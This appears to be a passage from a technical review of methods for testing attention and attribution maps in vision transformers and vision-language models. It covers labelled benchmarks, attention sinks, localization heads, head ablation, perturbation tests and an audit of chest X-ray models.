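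Rao and colleagues left transformers to future work, and neither test would work well on attention maps. In a transformer, every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer, so DiPart would disconnect almost nothing. DiFull would require a separate CLS token for each photograph, with no attention between photographs. Each token's attention would then be entirely on its own photograph, so even an untrained transformer would score 100%.

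### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras and colleagues developed their mass and rank accuracy metrics for CLEVR-XAI, a set of 10,000 computer-rendered scenes. Each scene has 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders at random positions on a plain grey surface. The objects come in eight colours, two materials and two sizes.

Each image comes with questions, such as what the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The program that generates a question also identifies the object needed to answer it and produces that object's mask. There are 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 that are more complex.

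Arras and colleagues tested ten methods on a Relation Network, which combines a small convolutional network for the image with a text network for the question. The model answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table shows where the attribution fell for those correct answers, as average percentages of the total.

| Method | On the object in question | On other objects | On the background |
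|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 85 | 11 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 26 | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 58 | 14 | 28 |
| Gradient | 49 | 17 | 34 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 23 | 68 |

Integrated gradients put as little attribution on the background as LRP did, but more than twice as much on the wrong objects. A test with a single foreground mask would not have shown this difference.

Grad-CAM did well in the grid test but came last here, probably partly because its maps are coarse. A grid cell is a quarter of the image, while many of the rendered objects are small. For large target objects, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, but still only 29% of its attribution fell on the object. A method's ranking in one constructed test therefore may not hold in another.

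The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Arras and colleagues used the masks to choose the best settings for each method. With integrated gradients, for example, starting from an image of the average colour gave 0.71, but starting from the more common black image gave 0.27. Someone explaining a new model has no masks and could easily choose the worse setting.

The network can answer some questions using evidence outside the mask, such as a shadow that may reveal an object's shape or neighbouring objects that may help to judge its size. To check whether this mattered, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which is visible only on the object itself. The three best methods improved by at most 0.02, so evidence outside the mask doesn't seem to explain much of the missing attribution.

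The network's uncertainty explains some of the shortfall. When Arras and colleagues kept only answers to which the network gave a probability above 0.99999, LRP's score rose from 0.85 to 0.90. A less confident answer may depend on several objects, in which case a faithful map should mark them all.

For complex questions, it isn't always clear which objects the network needs. To name the colour of the sphere behind a red cube, it has to find the cube as well. Arras and colleagues therefore made several masks for each question. The narrowest contains only the objects that the question singles out, and the broadest question-specific mask contains every object considered in working out the answer. LRP scored 0.82 with the first and 0.91 with the second.

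A map that ignores the question would do badly on CLEVR-XAI for the same reason that raw attention can't exceed 25% on grids. If a scene has five objects and the test asks about each one once, the map's shares on those objects add up to at most 100%, so the average share on the right object is at most 20%. The dataset is therefore suitable only for testing attention that can change with the question.

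### Birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds also lets researchers measure what the model uses. It contains 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented bird species. Each species combines parts chosen from four beaks, three kinds of eyes, four kinds of feet, nine tails and six pairs of wings, which allow 2,592 possible birds. Hesse and colleagues can, for example, render the same bird without its beak and record how far the model's score for its species falls.

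Removing part of a photograph usually makes it look strange, which may itself cause a drop in the score. Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem by removing random parts from half of the training images, so that a bird without a beak, for example, would not be unusual for the models they tested.

They scored explanations on three qualities, each from 0 to 1:

- **Completeness** measures whether the parts a map marks as important are enough for the model's answer, and whether removing them changes it. Maps lose points for marking parts that don't matter.
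- **Correctness** compares the order of the parts by attribution with their order by effect on the model. If ρ is the average rank correlation between the two, the score is (1 + ρ)/2, so chance is 0.5.
- **Contrast** uses two other species that each share two different parts with the bird in the picture. The map for each species should put more attribution on its own two parts than the other species' map does. Chance is again 0.5.

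The study covered 24 combinations of model and method, eight of them with ViT-Base. The table shows six of those eight.

| Method on ViT-Base | Completeness | Correctness | Contrast | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Input times gradient | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
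| Rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.52 |

Rollout has the lowest mean only because it is class-agnostic. It produces the same map for both species, so neither map can put more attribution on its own species' parts, and the contrast score is 0. Rollout did slightly better than Chefer and colleagues' method on correctness, and it averages 0.79 over completeness and correctness alone, compared with 0.82 for theirs. Rollout was fairly good at showing which parts this transformer used, but it can't explain why the model chose one species over another.

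None of the methods reliably ranked the parts by importance. The best correctness score, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. Small differences between methods' scores also mean little, because when Hesse and colleagues trained ViT-Base a second time, the mean score for integrated gradients changed by 0.035, nearly as much as the gap between it and the top method's score.

One weakness of the correctness score is that it adds up the attribution within each part, so an even map would rank the parts by size. If larger parts also tend to matter more, that map would score above chance. An even map would therefore be a useful baseline.

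Removing parts one at a time can also underestimate their importance. Suppose the model can recognise a species by either its beak or its tail. Removing only one leaves the other, so the score doesn't drop much. A map that correctly marks both would lose points. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the model as if it processed each part separately. The completeness score partly makes up for this, because it removes or keeps several parts together.

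The most obvious objection to FunnyBirds is that its cartoonish birds are not photographs. Hesse and colleagues reply that a method should at least be able to explain a model trained on simple images. They also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, which made little difference because the models learned to ignore them. Models of real photographs, however, may rely on backgrounds, textures and thousands of other cues. ViT-Base barely relied on background objects in FunnyBirds, since removing one almost never lowered its score by 5% or more, so the test avoids a problem that makes photographs hard to interpret. Good results on FunnyBirds are therefore only weak evidence that a method works on photographs, though poor results are a good reason to distrust it. Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images as well.

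### Planted objects and shortcuts

Researchers can also build a known cue into the images and check whether the maps highlight it. Arras and colleagues describe an earlier dataset of rendered flowers in which the classes differ mainly in the colour of the petals or the stem. The score is the IoU between the map and the part that distinguishes the class. Each image contains a single flower, always the same size, so the task is less varied than the one in CLEVR-XAI.

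A model trained on images with a planted cue may learn to use something else. Suppose a researcher adds a small red square to every training photograph of a boat. The square predicts the label perfectly, but the classifier could still learn to recognise boats, or use both. To test this, the researcher can add the square to photographs of dogs. If the answer changes from "dog" to "boat", the square caused the change, and a map for "boat" should mark it. If the answer is still "dog", the square isn't the right region, and the picture shouldn't count towards the score. Similarly, the contrast test in FunnyBirds includes a picture only if removing the parts affects the model's scores for the two species as expected.

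A map could also mark the red square just because it stands out. To rule this out, the researcher can train a second network on photographs in which the square is equally common in every class. The square then no longer helps to predict the class, so it should get less attribution than in the first network.

In BAM, a dataset by Yang and Kim, each picture has an object pasted into an unrelated scene. Yang and Kim train one classifier to label the object and another to label the scene, using the same pictures. The object should then get more attribution in the first classifier than in the second.

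Such a comparison is between two models instead of two classes, so unlike the grid test, it can provide evidence about raw attention. But the researcher has to train both networks in full, because classifiers that share a frozen transformer also share its attention maps.

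## Testing attention in vision-language models

An image classifier's raw attention gives one map per photograph, whichever class is being tested. A vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in words, can give a different map for each question, so its attention can score above the 25% that a classifier's raw attention always averages in the grid test. But the label has to mark the object that the question is about, and the researcher has many more maps to choose from.

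Most of these models have three parts. A vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into a grid of vectors. A projector converts these into image tokens, which have the same format as the vectors a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image tokens followed by the question. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the image tokens are the same for every question. The attention map changes with the question because the text token's query changes. The text token divides its attention between image and text tokens, but the map shows only the weights on the image tokens. These weights add up to less than 1, and in most heads the image gets only a small share.

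### Choosing the token and the layer

A language model picks each new token using the vector at the position just before it. The attention that leads to "horse" in "a horse" is therefore in the attention map's row for "a". The model computes the row for "horse" only after choosing that word.

*Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) drew its maps from the last token of a phrase, because that token can gather information from the whole phrase. *LOCUS* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the position that predicts the first token of the answer. If nothing comes between the question and the answer, this position is the question's last token. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) averaged over all the tokens of the answer, and *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) made a separate map for every word.

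| Study | Token | Heads | Location labels used to choose heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Last token of the phrase | The same three for all images | None |
| Tao and colleagues | Position before the first answer token | Average of all heads and layers | None |
| Park and colleagues | All answer tokens | The 20 with the most attention in the box | Boxes for 200 images |
| Wahba and colleagues | Position before each word | A new selection for each word | None |

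A model can start using an object's region before it names the object, so the name is not the only word worth testing. Wahba and colleagues found that maps for small words such as "a" already favoured the object that the model was about to name. For a phrase such as "a horse", they measured how well the map for "a" overlapped with the horse, then subtracted its average overlap with the other objects in the caption. Across six models the difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.1 to 3.2), so the effect is real but small. Subtracting the other objects is a useful control for any question-dependent map, because a map that marks every object equally scores zero.

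The last layer, which the DINO protocol uses for image classifiers, is a poor default for vision-language models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the 20 heads that Park and colleagues found most attentive to the right object are all in layers 14 to 19. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, the top 20 heads are all in layers 17 to 23.

### Labels that match the question

RefCOCO pairs phrases with boxes drawn round objects in COCO photographs. A phrase such as "third from right" picks out one object among several of the same kind, so a map that highlights every object of that kind isn't enough. If a picture has phrases for two different objects, researchers can score the map for one phrase against the box for the other. A good map should score much lower on the wrong box. The related set RefCOCO+ excludes location words such as "left", so it better tests whether a model can find an object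 by its appearance.

In Toloka's dataset, crowd workers wrote questions whose answer is an object in the picture, and the label is a box round that object. The question needn't name the object. It might ask what would keep someone dry, and the box would be round an umbrella. The dataset therefore tests whether attention reaches an object the model has to infer. It was harder than RefCOCO for the models Park and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a sufficiently accurate box for 86.2% of the RefCOCO phrases but only 67.4% of the Toloka questions.

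V* Bench has 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large, cluttered photographs. Some ask about an attribute, such as an object's colour, and others about the relative position of two objects. Bounding boxes mark the evidence for each question, but the model answers in words and never has to state a location, so researchers can measure its attention during an ordinary task. The benchmark has two drawbacks. Each question changes accuracy by about half a percentage point, and attention measurements on small targets are sensitive to the patch grid.

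Researchers can also use COCO and PASCAL VOC masks with captions that the model generates. Wahba and colleagues matched nouns in the captions to the annotated classes, then compared the map for each noun with the mask. This tests many objects per picture without written questions. But it leaves out objects that are in the caption and not in the picture, because they have no mask, and people would most like to know what the model attended to in those cases.

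### Attention sinks

Some image tokens receive high attention whatever the text is about. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B the same few patches received high attention for both "knife" and "cup". They call these patches visual attention sinks. Most of them are in the background, like the artifacts in image encoders.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a sink's vector has extremely large values at positions 1415 and 2533. The same two positions are extreme in the token that marks the beginning of a text, a well-known sink in the underlying language model. Kang and colleagues use these positions to identify sinks without a question or a label. They divide the larger of the two absolute values by the root mean square of the whole vector, and count the token as a sink if the result is at least 20.

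When Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens' attention to the sinks, performance barely changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a large drop. A high weight can have little effect because the layer multiplies it by the token's transformed vector before adding the result to the text token. If that vector is short, the token contributes little. They measured the length of the product and found that the sinks contributed much less than other image tokens.

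Sinks distort localization scores much as artifacts do in image classifiers. Suppose an object's patches hold 15% of the map's attention mass, two sinks hold 50%, and the other patches hold 35%. Removing the sinks and rescaling the rest raises the object's share to 30%. If a sink lies inside the object's box, it inflates the score instead, and the map scores well for every question about that object. Researchers should therefore report the object's attention mass with and without sinks.

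Kang and colleagues also moved 60% of the attention on sinks to other image tokens, but only in heads that already gave most of their image attention to non-sink tokens. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, from 62.0 to 63.5. When they did the same in every head, the model could no longer produce usable answers, so attention serves different purposes in different heads.

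### Three heads that find the object

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average map over all heads is sparse and noisy, but a few individual heads reliably mark the object that a phrase describes. Kang and colleagues call them localization heads and find them without using any boxes. They first discard heads that give little attention to the image as a whole. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cut-off is a share of 0.24. They then measure how scattered each remaining map is. They keep the patches above the map's mean, group those that touch into clusters, and compute the spatial entropy

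H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is cluster i's share of the kept patches. A single cluster has an entropy of 0, two equal clusters have 0.69, and ten isolated patches have 2.30. Over 1,000 phrases from RefCOCO's training set, they count how often each head is among the ten with the lowest entropy. The three most frequent become the localization heads.

To draw a box, they smooth the three maps, add them together, apply a threshold, and enclose what remains. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotator's box for 87.2% of RefCOCO's validation phrases. Shikra-13B, which has the same kind of language model but was also trained to output boxes, reached 87.8%. The attention in three heads therefore locates the described object about as well as a model trained to do so.

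When Kang and colleagues chose the most compact maps separately for each image, instead of using the same heads for all images, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 67.4%. A compact map can highlight the wrong object, and only consistency over many images shows which heads locate the object the phrase describes.

They compared different numbers of heads on the validation set, and three worked best for most models. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the overlap between predicted and labelled masks was 71.7% with one head, 76.1% with three and 65.7% with five. They also report results on the validation set, but the separate test sets are a better measure because they weren't used to choose the number of heads. The boxes were right for 90.0% and 83.3% of phrases on the test sets, so choosing three heads can't explain much of the result.

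Selecting heads on the test images can inflate scores more in vision-language models than in image classifiers because there are more heads to choose from. Under the assumptions that gave an inflation of 3.7 points for ViT-Base's 144 heads, the inflation for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 784 heads would be about 4.5 points. Selecting heads on one dataset and testing them on another avoids this. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 15 of the 20 heads that Park and colleagues list for RefCOCO are also on their list for Toloka, so the selection should carry over well.

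### What happens without these heads

Kang and colleagues did not test whether the model needs its localization heads. Park and colleagues did a test of this kind with heads that they call visual retrieval heads. Each head's score for one picture is

score = (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ aₜⱼ

where T is the number of answer tokens, t runs over these tokens and j over the image tokens that overlap the labelled box. They average this score over 200 pictures, take the 20 highest-scoring heads and set their output to zero. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes that the models then state.

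| Model | RefCOCO, all heads | 20 random heads off | 20 retrieval heads off | Toloka, all heads | 20 random heads off | 20 retrieval heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 7.5 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 | 77.7 | 76.5 | 5.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 1.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.1 | 67.0 | 61.3 | 10.3 |

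Without these heads, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still wrote boxes in the correct format but put them in the wrong place. Switching off the 20 heads found on RefCOCO also lowered its accuracy on a set of counting questions from 83.9% to 61.5%, while switching off random heads made almost no difference.

The RefCOCO evaluation originally included the 200 pictures used to find the heads. Removing them changed the results by about 0.1 points at most. A small change was expected, since they made up only 2% of the 8,811 examples, but it shows that the large drops also occur on pictures not used to select the heads. Seven other models, each tested on 500 separate pictures, showed similar drops.

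The heads seem to belong to the language model more than to the vision encoder. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B both build on Llama 3. When Park and colleagues found the top heads in Magma and switched off the heads at the same positions in LLaVA-NeXT, its accuracy fell from 85.8% to 5.8%. A researcher could therefore choose heads on one model and test them on a related one.

Park and colleagues conclude that attention from answer tokens identifies important heads better than attention from the prompt. Turning off 20 heads chosen from answer tokens reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy to 20.4%, compared with 51.1% for heads chosen from prompt tokens. But with 50 heads off, the prompt-based choice lowered accuracy slightly more, to 7.2% compared with 9.3%. It also lowered accuracy more in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with five heads off. Answer tokens are a sensible default, but their advantage depends on the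 model and the number of heads turned off.

They also conclude that it matters little whether a head is scored by its attention mass in the box or by how often its peak falls there, but this holds for only two of the four models. In InternVL3.5-8B, accuracy was 64.0% after switching off 20 heads chosen by their peaks, compared with 32.0% for heads chosen by mass. Qwen3-VL-8B showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

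Switching off a whole head also removes the information it takes from text tokens, so the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the head's attention to the object mattered. Random heads are also a fairly weak control, because most heads attend little to the image. A stricter control would be to switch off heads that attend strongly to the image but not to the object.

### Heads that matter for one word

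Wahba and colleagues intervene more narrowly. They block only a head's attention to image tokens, and only at the position that predicts the word they want to explain. Running this test for every head and word would take too long, so they estimate its result from gradients. Let Aⱼ be the head's attention to token j, and Gⱼ the gradient of the word's score with respect to that attention. The estimated fall in the score from blocking a set R of image tokens is

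Δ(R) ≈ Σⱼ Aⱼ (Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Σⱼ Aⱼ)

where both sums run over R, and Ḡ is the average of G over all tokens, weighted by attention. Subtracting Ḡ is necessary because the blocked attention moves to the other tokens.

Suppose a head puts 0.3 of its attention on a boat, 0.2 on water and 0.5 on text, with gradients of 4, 0 and 1 for the word "boat". Then Ḡ = 1.7, and blocking the boat lowers the score by 0.3 × 2.3 / 0.7, or about 1. Another head might put 0.6 on the boat and 0.4 on text, with a gradient of 1 for both. Its map fits the boat's mask better, but blocking the boat changes nothing, because the text supports the word equally well.

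WISH, the method built on this estimate, keeps the image tokens whose contribution is positive, ranks all heads by the formula and selects heads from the top until the scores level off. For the word "sheep" in one caption, it selected 71 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads. Blocking the selected heads' attention to the whole image lowered the log-probability of object words by 0.21 to 0.88 on PASCAL VOC and by 0.53 to 1.75 on COCO, depending on the model. The smallest of these drops leaves a word 81% as likely as before, and the largest leaves it 17% as likely. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04.

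Wahba and colleagues also selected heads by how well their maps fitted the object's mask and by how much of their attention fell inside it. On average, the heads selected in these ways had at most 37% of the effect of WISH's heads. WISH had an advantage because it selects heads by estimating almost the same quantity that the test measures. Even so, the result shows that choosing the heads with the best localization scores can miss many of the heads that matter for a word.

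Differences between the tests may explain why Park and colleagues, by contrast, found large drops after switching off heads that attend to the labelled box. In their main test, the model has to state a location, which it can hardly do without finding the object. Naming a sheep doesn't require its exact position, and earlier words in the caption may already make "sheep" likely. Wahba and colleagues also leave the attention of earlier text tokens intact, so image information can still reach the word through those tokens.

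Selecting heads also improved localization in WISH, which computes its maps from gradients rather than attention weights. Averaged over six models, the maps' IoU on PASCAL VOC was 36.6 with the selected heads and 17.4 with random heads. Using every head that had a positive score diluted the useful maps and gave an IoU of 26.5.

### Small targets and averaged heads

LOCUS is a method for training models to answer questions about small details. The model receives a photograph and a small crop from it, and must predict the box the crop came from. Most of the reward is the IoU between the predicted and true boxes. After training, the model answers ordinary questions without crops.

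Tao and colleagues used V* Bench to check whether this training changed the model's attention. Their main measure, Attention-in-Box, is the attention mass in the labelled box, counting only image tokens. They also define Peak-in-Box, which is the same as the pointing game, but give results only for Attention-in-Box. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after different kinds of training.

| Training task | Accuracy on V* Bench | Attention-in-Box compared with the original |
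|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | – |
| Find a crop of a large object | 81.2% | Higher |
| Find a small object from a description | 83.8% | Lower |
| Find a crop of a small object (LOCUS) | 87.4% | Highest |

The model trained with descriptions answered eight more of the 191 questions correctly than the original model, even though its attention to the evidence fell. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to use Attention-in-Box as a substitute for accuracy. LOCUS gained 15 correct answers, and its extra attention to the evidence appeared mainly from layer 19 onward.

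Like other averages over heads, Attention-in-Box can hide a head that puts almost all of its image attention on the object, whichever way the average is taken. Suppose one of a layer's 28 heads gives 40% of its attention to the image, with 90% of that share in the box. The other 27 each give 5% to the image, with 2% of that in the box. Averaging the weights first, as Tao and colleagues do, gives an Attention-in-Box of 22%. Computing the share for each head and then averaging gives 5%.

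Sinks also complicate the measure, because their weight counts toward the total. Training that weakened the sinks would raise Attention-in-Box even if the object received no more attention. Converting the box to the image-token grid also enlarges it, because every cell it touches counts. If each cell covers 28 by 28 pixels, an object of 20 by 20 pixels that lies where four cells meet has a target almost eight times its area. This enlargement doesn't make comparisons between versions of one model unfair, but the raw percentage has to be compared with a chance level calculated from the enlarged target.

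Averaging attention over all heads doesn't always hide the object. In Park and colleagues' examples, the average concentrates on the right object, whereas in LLaVA-1.5-7B it is noisy. They studied newer models and worked mainly with answer tokens instead of the prompt's last token. Either difference might explain the contrast. Plotting the average beside a few heads chosen on other images would show whether averaging hides the object in a given case.

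### The box a model states and the place it attends to

Many vision-language models can write the coordinates of a box. The box is another answer, with its own errors, rather than a record of where the model looked. Before LOCUS training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79.6% of the V* Bench questions correctly, but when it was asked to find small crops in COCO photographs, its boxes had a mean IoU of only 0.16 with the true ones. The two tests use different pictures and tasks, but a model that gives inaccurate boxes may still be able to use small details.

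Training with descriptions rewarded the model for stating accurate boxes, but its attention to the evidence on V* Bench went down. A model can also attend to the right place and still give the wrong answer. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, both the original model and the LOCUS version attended to a multicoloured Apple logo but named only one colour.

An attention map can also show uncertainty that a box can't express. For the phrase "third from right" in a picture of bananas, one of the localization heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B marked both the third and the fourth banana. A single box would have to enclose either one of them or both.

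A test should check the model's stated box and its attention map separately against the label. The map should come from the model's answer to the original question, because asking for coordinates is a different task and may change the attention.

### Counting shapes on a plain background

Counting requires attention to many objects at once. For *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) generated 512-by-512-pixel images with up to 50 non-overlapping shapes. They changed one property at a time, such as the colour of the shapes or the texture of the background, while keeping the shapes in the same places. They also varied the question, from a request to count the distinct objects to one that specified pattern, colour and shape. Since they generated the images, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to objects.

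The study used gradient-weighted attention and Grad-CAM maps, not raw attention. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Kimi-VL, it measured how much the maps overlapped with the objects and with the background.

On textured backgrounds, mentioning the objects' colour made the gradient-weighted maps overlap more with the objects and improved the counts, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average error falling from 64% of the true count to 21%. With textured objects, more detailed questions improved the overlap in both models, but Kimi-VL's counting error rose from 7.6% with the simplest question to 17.4% with the most detailed.

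The number of objects had a similar effect. The maps responded to the questions similarly for fewer than ten objects and for more than 30, but the errors were much larger in the crowded images. This is probably because the mask treats all the objects as one region. A map can cover that region well even if it blurs neighbouring objects together, which makes them hard to count. The share of objects that have their own peak in the map would be a better score.

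Sengupta and colleagues also changed the attention directly, using object masks from a segmentation model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, doubling the attention on object patches in the middle layers raised the average error from 8% to 27%, although it made the attention fit the objects better. Doubling it in the late layers and halving the attention on the background lowered the error to 7%.

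## Testing whether the attended region changes the answer

Sengupta and colleagues changed a model's attention weights and recorded the effect on its answers. Most researchers change the image instead. If a map marks the region a model uses, hiding that region should change the answer more than hiding an equal area elsewhere. This perturbation test needs no mask or box because it compares the map with the model's output.

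### Hiding and restoring regions in order

A deletion test hides the patches of an image from brightest to dimmest on the map and records the model's score for its answer after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order. Each test produces a curve, usually summarized by the area under it, which is the average score over all the steps. A good map gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

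Suppose a picture contains a hull, a sail, water and sky, and a model gives "boat" a probability of 0.9. Hiding the hull or the sail lowers the probability by 0.4 each, and hiding the water or the sky changes nothing. If a map ranks the hull and sail first, hiding the parts one at a time in that order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the area under the curve is 0.30. Hiding the water and sky first gives 0.70, and random orders average 0.50. The 0.30 should be compared with the random average, because a model that fails as soon as anything is missing would produce a small area for every map.

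If the hull or the sail alone is enough to produce a probability of 0.9, hiding only one of them has no effect, as with the beak and tail in FunnyBirds. But adding either one to an empty image raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Deletion tests whether a region is necessary when the rest of the image is visible, while insertion tests whether it is sufficient when the rest is hidden.

The shape of the hidden area matters as well as its size. Twenty patches can cover a whole object if they form one block, but usually leave it recognisable if they are scattered. Hiding a map's single compact bright area may therefore change the answer more than hiding scattered random patches, wherever that area lies. Hiding a block of the same shape elsewhere, or the area marked by another image's map, is a stricter control. Moved boxes and shuffled maps are stricter controls in localization tests for the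 same reason.

### What to put in place of a hidden patch

The method of hiding patches can determine the result of a deletion test. Poolpol and colleagues repeated their test on breast MRI scans with four methods. Two filled the patches with black or white, each ten standard deviations from the average intensity and outside the range of any test scan. The third filled them with the scan's own lowest intensity, and the fourth excluded them from the transformer's attention so that the model never processed them.

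| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Excluded from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Every column uses the same maps. With black patches, the best map led random removal by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did worse than random. When the model never processed the hidden patches, the best maps led by 0.176. The black squares probably damaged the predictions regardless of what they covered, because they were unlike anything in the training scans. Excluding patches from attention avoids this problem, but it works only for transformers and still leaves the model with fewer patches than usual.

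The fill also changed which method came first. Gradient-weighted rollout was ahead by 0.001 with black patches, and Grad-CAM was ahead by 0.010 with white ones. Both gaps are well within the margin of error, so neither result shows that one method is better.

Another remedy is to retrain the model on images with the marked regions removed, so that it gets used to missing regions. Poolpol and colleagues mention a benchmark that does this, in which several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking. But the retrained network is a different model, and it may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. FunnyBirds avoids this problem because its models are trained from the start on images that include birds with missing parts.

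The fill used to hide part of an image can also look like evidence for an answer. A grey square on a chest X-ray resembles a cloudy area in the lung, a common sign of disease, so hiding healthy tissue might push a model towards "yes". Repeating the test with a blurred patch is an easy way to check for this.

Hiding things can do general damage that has nothing to do with the region. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tries to subtract this damage. It blocks some heads' attention to the image while a vision-language model answers a multiple-choice question, first with a photograph of the correct answer and then with an unrelated photograph:

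contrast = (drop in the answer's probability with the right photograph) − (drop with the unrelated one)

The second drop was close to zero, so subtracting it made little difference. Comparisons with other heads were more useful. Blocking attention-sink heads, whole layers or random sets of up to 400 heads gave contrasts of at most 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the selected heads. To test one region, the same work blocks attention to one cell in a grid of four pictures, then to another cell of equal size.

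### An audit of chest X-ray models

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) combines labels with perturbation tests to check heatmaps from medical vision-language models, which answer questions such as whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart.

Bustos, Salinas and Pertusa (2019) introduced PadChest, which has more than 160,000 X-rays from 67,000 patients at a Spanish hospital. *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) presented a smaller version for reports that link each finding to a place in the image. According to *Step-CoT* (2026), radiologists removed low-quality studies from this version and drew boxes around the findings. Sadanandan and Behzadan's audit used 637 PadChest cases with boxes; 643 cases from CheXlocalize, which has radiologists' pixel masks for ten kinds of finding; and 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, which has boxes.

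The main model was MedGemma-4B, in its original form and in two fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuning was meant to keep the model's answers consistent when a question is reworded. It changed layers 15 to 19 in one version and all 34 layers in the other. The audit also included LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general one. To check that the localization tests could detect a good map, the audit used Grad-CAM maps from two convolutional classifiers trained on chest X-rays.

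For the PadChest boxes, the researchers averaged the last text token's attention over all heads and layers 10 to 20, then kept the tenth of patches with the highest attention. For the original MedGemma, the overlap between these patches and the true box was 0.037, lower than with a shifted box (0.042), a box of random size (0.048) or a box far away (0.052), so the attention did not favour the finding. The 95% interval for the true box is 0.031 to 0.044, so its overlap is clearly lower than that of the random-size and faraway boxes, but not clearly lower than that of the shifted box.

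Averaging the heads may have contributed to this. In LLaVA-1.5, three heads located objects that the average over all heads obscured. Sadanandan and Behzadan got the same result when they tried nine groups of layers, but that doesn't show what individual heads do.

On CheXlocalize, no map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its mass inside the radiologist's mask. Both classifiers passed, scoring significantly higher with the true masks than with shuffled ones on every metric. A share below 22% does not by itself count against a map, because one of these classifiers had only 20.9% of its mass in the mask, slightly less than the 21.4% for the fully fine-tuned MedGemma. As with Cedro and Chlebus's X-ray maps, a small share can be better than chance when the marked area is small, and this MedGemma version scored 6.6 percentage points higher with the true masks than with shuffled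 ones. Its attention also peaked inside the mask in 42.9% of cases, compared with 37.5% for that classifier.

The stronger evidence comes from hiding patches. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced each of the 256 patches in turn with grey and recorded

δ = m(original) − m(patch hidden)

where m is the margin by which the model prefers its answer. Arranging the 256 values in their 16 by 16 grid gives a map of influence. If attention marked the influential patches, the two maps would have a clearly positive rank correlation. The table compares them on PadChest.

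| Model | Attention inside the box | Influence inside the box | Rank correlation of the two maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | 8.7% | 14.8% | −0.098 |
| MedGemma, layers 15–19 fine-tuned | 8.5% | 14.7% | −0.050 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | 9.1% | 18.0% | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.8% | 3.1% | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 6.6% | 0.5% | +0.137 |

A correlation of −0.098 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ranks, so attention is nearly unrelated to influence and isn't a guide to what the model ignores. Attention sinks, which receive high attention but have little effect, could produce a weak negative correlation. Hiding one small patch at a time also misses evidence spread over many patches, such as the outline of an enlarged heart. That would weaken a positive correlation, but it doesn't readily explain a negative one.

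The first two columns of figures show why attention and influence need separate tests. In the MedGemma models, a larger share of the influence than of the attention was inside the radiologist's box, so attention understated their use of the finding. In Qwen3-VL, about a fifth of the attention was in the box, but only 3.1% of the influence was. A reader of Qwen3-VL's heatmap would therefore overestimate how much the marked finding mattered to the answer.

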